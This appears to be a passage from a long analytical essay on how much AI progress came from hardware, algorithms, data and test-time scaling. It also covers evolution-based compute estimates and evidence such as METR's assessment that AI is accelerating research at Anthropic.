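Experiments on ordinary test questions seem to conflict. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared parallel attempts, which were independent of each other, with sequential attempts, in which the model reread and improved its earlier work. It tested five open models on three sets of mathematics and science questions and gave both methods the same number of tokens. The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost narrowly in one. The largest gap was on a 2025 mathematics exam, where Qwen3-235B answered 76.7% of the questions correctly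 with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones. The gap was often much smaller. On graduate-level science questions, for example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 72.7% with sequential attempts and 71.2% with parallel ones.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite on the same mathematics exam and on programming problems. Parallel attempts did better than sequential ones across several model families, including Google's Gemini 2.5. Letting the sequential method vote didn't close the gap. Longer inputs didn't explain it either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.2% compared with 62.2%. The most likely cause was that models explore less once they have seen an earlier answer. They thought for less time, made small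 changes and sometimes repeated the same wrong solution word for word. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that sequential methods commonly get stuck in this way.

Differences in the set-ups explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a hard mathematics problem, so a parallel attempt could run out of tokens while a sequential one could continue from earlier work. Gu and colleagues allowed full-length attempts and compared equal numbers of answers, although the sequential answers used less thinking. Together with the maze experiment, their results suggest that a model first needs a chain of reasoning long enough for the problem, and that fresh attempts then often help more than asking it to reconsider. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) supports the second point. With a budget of 16,000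 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than a single chain that researchers kept extending by telling the model to wait and think more.

Useful criticism can make revision much more effective. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion weights to check its own programs and explain what was wrong with them, then tested it on 456 hard problems from programming competitions. The model either revised each program in response to a criticism (the sequential method) or wrote several programs and chose the one that passed most of its own checks (the parallel method).

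| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Parallel attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated revision, longer | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 parallel series of revisions | 7.6 million | 61% |

Revision made better use of each token but stopped helping at about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 series of revisions in parallel raised the score by another six points, because different series tried different approaches. Each series averaged about 475,000 tokens, so with enough chips the combined method could take little longer than one long series. Gaining those six points took 15 times as much computing, which is an inefficient use of hardware but worthwhile for a user who needs the answer quickly.

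The parallel method fell short mainly because the model did not always pick a correct program when it had written one. In one test, the model wrote eight programs for each problem. At least one was correct for 54% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one for only 43% when it checked each program once. With eight checks per program, this rose to 48%. A perfect checker would have reached 54% with the same programs.

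Parallel attempts therefore work best when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success and a reliable test can identify the right answer. *BatchParScale* (2026) notes that repeated attempts worked especially well under these conditions in an earlier large experiment by Brown and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, a company can get more correct answers quite directly by using more chips. The same applies to large projects that divide into parts with separate tests, such as Fable 5.2's operating system. Generating a thousand drafts of a legal argument would help much less, because there is no similarly reliable test for choosing the best one.

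## How much of AI progress came from hardware

Researchers usually separate the effect of more chips from that of better methods by comparing how a model's performance varies with its training compute and with its release date. If a newer model matches an older one with a third of the training compute, they attribute the difference to algorithmic progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore cover all the improvement that more compute doesn't explain, so they also include any measurement errors.

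### The estimate of threefold progress a year

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and added the year of publication, Y, to the Hoffmann scaling law:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

As before, L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The equation omits the irreducible loss because the data were not sufficient to estimate it precisely. The constants a and b set how much each error shrinks per year if N and D stay the same, so better methods work like extra weights and extra text. If better methods double both the effective number of weights and the effective amount of text every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months, because training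 compute is proportional to N × D.

In the fit, the training compute needed to reach a given loss also halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew by a factor of 22 billion. That is about 34 doublings, and 20 of them, or 58%, came from more computing power.

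Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, including 93% for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. Better chips account for only part of the growth in compute, since Moore's law alone gives a factor of just 32 in ten years. The rest came from using more chips and training for longer.

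The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since Ho and colleagues never found two models that far apart in efficiency. Better methods and bigger budgets also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. In a later review for Epoch AI, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The estimates in that review range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess is now about ten times a year with post-training included, and he gives an 80% chance that the rate is between two and 50.

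Hardware's share of progress depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 70% of the doublings in effective compute when methods improve twofold a year, 41% when they improve tenfold and 29% when they improve fiftyfold.

### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights) and the method for tracking word order. Most of the modern versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

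They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. All the tested improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly do the same job. Published estimates add a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks for each token, three for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens:

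$$7.9\times 2\times 3\times 1.6\approx 76$$

That leaves a gap of about 290-fold. To explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each. They took 1.9 as the irreducible loss and measured how far each model was above it:

$$\text{LSTM: } \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}\qquad\text{Transformer: } \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}$$

C is training compute in FLOP. The exponents look similar, but the transformer's error falls faster, so its advantage keeps growing. To match a transformer trained with C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

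$$C^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments it rose from a factor of 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. That total is the product of 352 from the switch to transformers, 3.7 from a better scaling rule, and about 2.6 from everything else.

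Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the scaling rule that OpenAI researchers had proposed in 2020. Under the old rule, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Under the corrected rule, both increase about 3.2-fold. The mistake did little damage in small training runs and much more in large ones. Correcting it and switching to transformers account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain, and the value of both changes depends on scale.

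These extrapolations reach five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML conference abstract gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. Someone might also find settings that make large LSTMs work better, since few researchers have tried. The exact total therefore deserves little confidence, but the finding that a few scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable, because it held under every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

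### Why a percentage split misleads

The fitted curves also show why nobody can cleanly separate hardware's contribution from the rest. This table compares each model with an LSTM trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. An entry of 15 means an LSTM would need 15 times as much compute to do as well.

| Training compute | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 1 | 15 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 1 million | 3.2 billion |

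Changing only the method gains a factor of 15, and changing only the compute gains a factor of a million. Together they gain 3.2 billion, over 200 times the product of the separate gains. The change of method accounts for 12% of the doublings if we count it first and 37% if we count it last. Both calculations are correct. Shapley values average such answers into a single percentage, which doesn't show how far apart they are.

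The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its methods. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement compared with ordinary transformers because they are exactly twice as good every year.

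Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. The gap may be wider, because other studies found that mixture-of-experts models gain much more than a factor of two in large training runs.

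Some methods help at any size. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) tested a 165-million-weight model and got a 3.5-fold gain from three techniques that don't need scale. But he found the largest gains in methods that need scale. Multi-query attention, for instance, reduces the memory a transformer needs. It seemed unimportant in 2019, when researchers tested it on models that fitted easily into memory, and became valuable once models grew too large to fit.

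Josephson also discusses DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had limited access to the best chips because of American export controls. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster GPUs for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek needed much less hardware because it used better methods. But the most effective of these methods work best at large scale, so a company with only a few dozen GPUs would have gained much less from them.

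### The hardware lottery

The chips that researchers have also affect which methods they develop. Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can look like a failure until the right hardware exists. For example, the value of backpropagation wasn't obvious for about 25 years, until AlexNet used it on cheap GPUs.

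The comparison between transformers and LSTMs counts FLOP, so an operation counts the same in either one. An LSTM's sequential updates leave much of a GPU idle, so the transformer's advantage is even larger when measured in hours or dollars. That advantage would be smaller on a chip built for fast sequential work. Researchers classify the switch to transformers as algorithmic progress, but some of its value came from how well transformers suit GPUs.

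Specialised chips may make the lottery harder to escape. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives, such as diffusion models for text, that might do better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common and so helping to create a market for them. Nvidia's low-precision tensor cores are an example. Still, a new method has to compete on chips that designers have spent years adapting to its rivals, so poor results on a GPU are only weak evidence that the method is worse.

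### Better methods on the same eight chips

One way to measure methods alone is to keep the hardware the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight H100s and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of text as quickly as possible. The project's page, *modded-nanogpt*, explains that the target matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His baseline took 45 minutes in May 2024. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists what changed in the first nine improvements, which the table groups by type:

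| Time before | Time after | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 31.4 minutes | Better-tuned training and a newer way to encode word order |
| 31.4 minutes | 22.3 minutes | A new optimizer, Muon, and refinements to it |
| 22.3 minutes | 15.2 minutes | Changes to the network's design |
| 15.2 minutes | 12.0 minutes | Muon's work spread across the GPUs, and newer software |
| 12.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes | More changes to the design |
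| 8.2 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 16-bit numbers for intermediate results |

By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A researcher's post on Backlist (2026) reports that it fell to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. After two years, the same eight chips did the job 35 times faster. Most of the gain came early, with a factor of 15 in the first eight months and 2.3 in the next 17.

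Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects this kind of slowdown. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that tuning a program to particular hardware can speed it up only so much, because a GPU can't be more than 100% busy. The contest also rewards tricks that suit one small model. But some of its ideas have proved more general. Developers later used one of them, Muon, to train the large model Kimi K2.

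The contest's final run must use eight H100s, but contestants can use any amount of hardware to look for improvements. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that worked on a related contest, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. The agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs that took 14,000 hours of GPU time.

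Byrnes also examined nanochat, a program by Karpathy that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests this division of the roughly 600-fold saving:

$$6\ \text{(cheaper hardware)}\times 5\ \text{(learning methods)}\times 2.5\ \text{(tuning to the hardware)}\times 8\ \text{(better data)}=600$$

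These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But they show how several modest improvements, the largest of them in data, can combine into a large total.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks data deserves far more credit than it gets. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he observes that the Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics problems, code and exam-style questions, chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write training examples. Millidge offers little systematic evidence, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs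 on old and new data with the same compute.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

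The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to a 44-fold improvement, but when Patel and Han made both changes at once, efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. As with Gundlach's components, combining separate measurements overstates the total improvement.

The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but the largest training runs of 2026 used about 20 million times as much compute. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful filtering helps them a lot. A very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han add that much work on model design was meant to stop large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work saves little compute in a small model but lets developers use far more compute in a large one.

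### The falling cost of a given ability

Price is another measure of progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

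The decline is fastest for new abilities. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score, but 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would mean a 75-fold and a fivefold fall. One possible reason for the faster early decline is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

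Prices therefore reflect competition as well as technology. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by studying open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed a threefold yearly reduction in the cost of running a model to better methods. Ho's threefold figure is for training, so the agreement may be a coincidence. They also found that the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that wrote longer answers.

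Once a leading model has reached an ability, the training compute needed to match it seems to fall even faster than its price. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level fell. The weighted average was 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, the author preferred the median because a few unusual models strongly affected the average. The post forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of two to 200.

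Developers may have needed more hardware to reach the same abilities first than such rates suggest. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but could be made only after BERT had been trained. Estimates of catch-up count only the small model's training, so they count savings that depend on earlier, larger runs as improvements in methods. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less, but their developers could learn from those leading models.

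### What reasoning models added

Progress became faster after developers introduced reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trends on four measures. On three of them, reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. One of the three combines results from many tests, and another does the same for mathematics alone. The third is METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

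The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write a working program and no outside tools. That may explain the difference, since developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, but the comparison also had only a year of earlier results. The three measures on which progress accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

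Dividing the credit here is even harder than in pretraining. Within a few months, developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, taught models to write chains of thought and let them use much more inference compute. A model gains little from writing more without this training, and can't use most of what it has learned if it must answer at once. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute, but it made each answer much more expensive.

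Higher spending on each task doesn't seem to explain the whole acceleration. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling around every three months even with a strict limit on cost. Redwood acknowledges that the models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which weakens the analysis, but the result is still good evidence that methods improved as well as budgets.

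### Could the computers of 2012 have done it?

Hardware growth after 2012 was necessary only if no method could have produced today's abilities on 2012 machines. Two tests show how much later methods can add. Ho and colleagues describe a test of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 computers did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 computers. In the other test, Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits at the same size but trained it with modern methods, and it made 60% fewer errors.

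A very determined government could probably have trained a language model as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, on 2012 hardware if it had known how and had had the same data. Training gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as training GPT-3, or about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, though it scores far higher on the MMLU exam. The fastest supercomputers of 2012 performed about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. One of them would have needed six months for this training at peak speed, or nearly two and a half years at 20% of peak, which large training runs often achieve.

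Training a leading 2026 model, at 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would have taken the 2012 machine more than 300 years at peak speed. Better methods may eventually close that gap. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then in about six years a model with today's best abilities could be trained with the compute used for GPT-3. At tenfold a year, it would take under three years. But these rates come partly from distillation, and Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones.

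The brain is evidence that much better methods are possible. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations during a human upbringing, which the 2012 supercomputer could have done in about 19 months. If that estimate is right, and a computer can learn as efficiently as a person, the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 2012. If a brain instead does 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, the supercomputer would have needed more than a million years.

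The transformer could have been discovered without later chips. On Gundlach's curves, it already beats the LSTM by a factor of 15 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which Nvidia's best GPU of 2012 could perform in about 40 minutes. Someone with the idea could have tested it on a single chip. Other discoveries depended much more on large machines. OpenAI noticed how well a model could learn from a few examples only after training GPT-3, and the error in the early scaling rule mattered little until training runs became large. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

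Growth in hardware was probably necessary for reaching today's abilities by 2026, since researchers made several of the key discoveries by training models too large for earlier machines. There is much less evidence that it was necessary in principle. Engineers who know the methods may one day reproduce many of these abilities on a computer from 2012, although some of those methods would have come from experiments that such a computer could not have run.

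## Whether computing power can produce the missing ideas

If today's methods still lack something important, as Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun believe, more computing power might help find it. In that case, computing power could be enough even if existing methods are not. A computer could search blindly for better methods, as evolution did, or run AI systems that do research.

### Re-running evolution

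Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer who knew how intelligence works. A programmer can imitate evolution with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of programs, keeps the ones that do best on a test, and repeats. With enough hardware and a suitable test, this might produce human-level AI even if no one has a theory of intelligence.

Cotra estimated the cost for the last anchor in her model. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time:

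$$10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times 10^{16}\ \text{s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The largest data centre of 2026 would need about two trillion years to do this. The largest training runs would have to grow 500-trillion-fold, which would take 21 years if they keep growing fivefold a year, as they do now, or 37 years if they grow 2.5-fold a year.

The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They allowed for 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in the world's animals, most of them in insects, and estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. Simulating a neuron can take from about 1 FLOP/s, if the program simplifies whole groups of neurons, to 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, if the model is very detailed. Their estimate ranges from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s,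 although their inputs multiply to 10<sup>34</sup> at the low end. A machine running at 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

A faithful re-run of evolution also can't be fully parallelized. Animals of the same generation can be simulated at the same time, but each generation depends on the survivors of the last. If neurons take five milliseconds per step, 600 million years contain about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequential steps. Even if a chip could update every neuron in one cycle of the A100's clock, the simulation would take about 85 years. At 4.5 microseconds per step, the time an A100 needs for a tiny matrix multiplication, it would take more than 500,000 years, however many chips shared the work.

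Engineers would not have to copy evolution so closely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and give the programs a smooth series of harder and harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by ten orders leaves 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, still about 50,000 times the largest training runs of 2026. Reducing it by 25 orders leaves 10<sup>16</sup>, which a single GPU from 2012 could perform in less than an hour. This range is too wide to show when such a search would become practical.

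The computing power required could also be higher, because the computer must simulate the animals' environment too. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, notes that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s. One such world would add almost nothing to the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s that Cotra allowed for all the brains alive at once. A separate world for every animal would need 50 million times as much computing power as the brains, and a realistic planet might need far more. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. That seems right, since programs already learn games and mathematics in very simple worlds, but nobody knows how simple the world can be when the goal is general intelligence.

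Shulman and Bostrom's main caution is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose it is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Anyone who asks how hard it is would still live on a planet where it appeared, just as they would if it were easy. If it is that hard, 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be enough for only one attempt, which would almost certainly fail.

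Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some readers will object to reaching this answer almost without looking at the evidence. Under the main alternatives, the details of the evolutionary record matter more. For example, the effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, so an ability that also evolved separately in unrelated animals is less likely to be a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be extremely hard to evolve, but that the record rules out many of the ways in which it could be hard. Evolution therefore supports the claim that search can produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that the search is feasible for us.

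### What trained models have found

AI developers can avoid most of this computation because they don't have to start with random changes. A model that has learned from the scientific literature can propose changes that have a reasonable chance of working, then use the results to choose the next ones.

The NanoGPT record set by Prime Intellect's agents, Mythos 5.2's method for modelling capsids and OpenAI's solutions to century-old mathematical problems suggest that AI models can find things people had not. They are weaker evidence that AI can supply the kind of missing idea Sutskever has in mind. The NanoGPT agents improved the record by only 2%, on a task where each experiment was short and produced a clear score. A new way for AI to learn on the job might need months of testing and could do worse than existing methods at first, as neural networks did before AlexNet.

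AI research also involves more than having ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research and development as a cycle of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI systems already write much of the code for experiments and help with the analysis. There is less evidence about their ability to choose ideas, but the paper mentions a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts.

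Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and the estimate measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes.

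### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on speed. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 people, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

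The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

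METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that AI's help contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that without it Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR ruled out only an increase in the growth rate of training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. Training compute was still growing. Anthropic also needs computing power to run the AI systems that assist its researchers and to test their ideas, so computing power could still have produced much of the acceleration through these uses.

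People inside the company reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

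Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times, and adding its newest unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of the study. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said revealing the exact causes risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster." This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

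The visible evidence is also less precise than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figure might be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was.

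The index also consists mainly of tasks that a program can easily check. AI could double the speed of progress on these tasks by helping researchers refine known methods, without bringing them any closer to reliable generalisation or continual learning. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might. The study is good evidence that AI speeds up research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that AI can find the ideas that research is missing.

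### Researchers and experiments

If AI does more of the research, a company can get more researchers by running more copies of a model. But most new ideas in AI fail, and researchers usually have to train a model to find out which ones work. The operations used in these tests are called experiment compute. If experiment compute doesn't grow with the supply of ideas, a larger research team may have to wait longer for results.

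Prime Intellect's 10,000 or so NanoGPT experiments took 14,000 hours of GPU time in total, or at most about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on H100s. That is a small fraction of the 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used in the largest training runs. But testing 10,000 ideas at a thousandth of the scale of those runs would take 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, as much as ten complete runs. Small tests can also be misleading, because some of the most valuable changes in AI's history gave only modest gains until models became large.

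Economists describe the trade-off with a formula that combines research labour, L, and experiment compute, C. A simple version gives them equal weight and measures both relative to their present levels:

$$\text{progress}=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}+\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The constant ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much adding more of the other helps. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if AI multiplies the labour while experiment compute stays the same.

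| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited research labour could at most double the rate of progress. Whether running more AI researchers on existing computers could transform the field therefore depends on the elasticity.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well compute can substitute for research labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got conflicting answers. When they measured experiment compute by the number of operations, labour and compute looked like very good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, the two looked like complements, meaning that neither is much use without the other. In the second version, a company with ten times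 as much compute can't run more full-sized experiments if its models also take ten times as much compute to train.

Which version is better depends on how large an experiment must be to give a reliable result. Sutskever's view that researchers can demonstrate a new idea on a small system supports the first version, while the gains that appear only at scale support the second. Whitfill and Wu also had data from only four companies, and from years in which people did the research, so their estimates may not apply to research done by AI. For example, an AI system that predicts well which ideas will work could skip many experiments that a human team would run.

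The same question affects how to interpret METR's result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute as well. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If compute doubles too, progress becomes twice as fast. To reach METR's figure of 1.9 times through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.2. If compute grows by the same factor as labour, both need to grow only 1.9-fold, and labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. If METR's 80% reflects that combined effect, AI's own share falls to about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below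 half.

The model also helps explain the gap between the polls and the benchmarks. If AI did make everyone 12 times as productive, progress would be only 3.9 times as fast without more compute for experiments.

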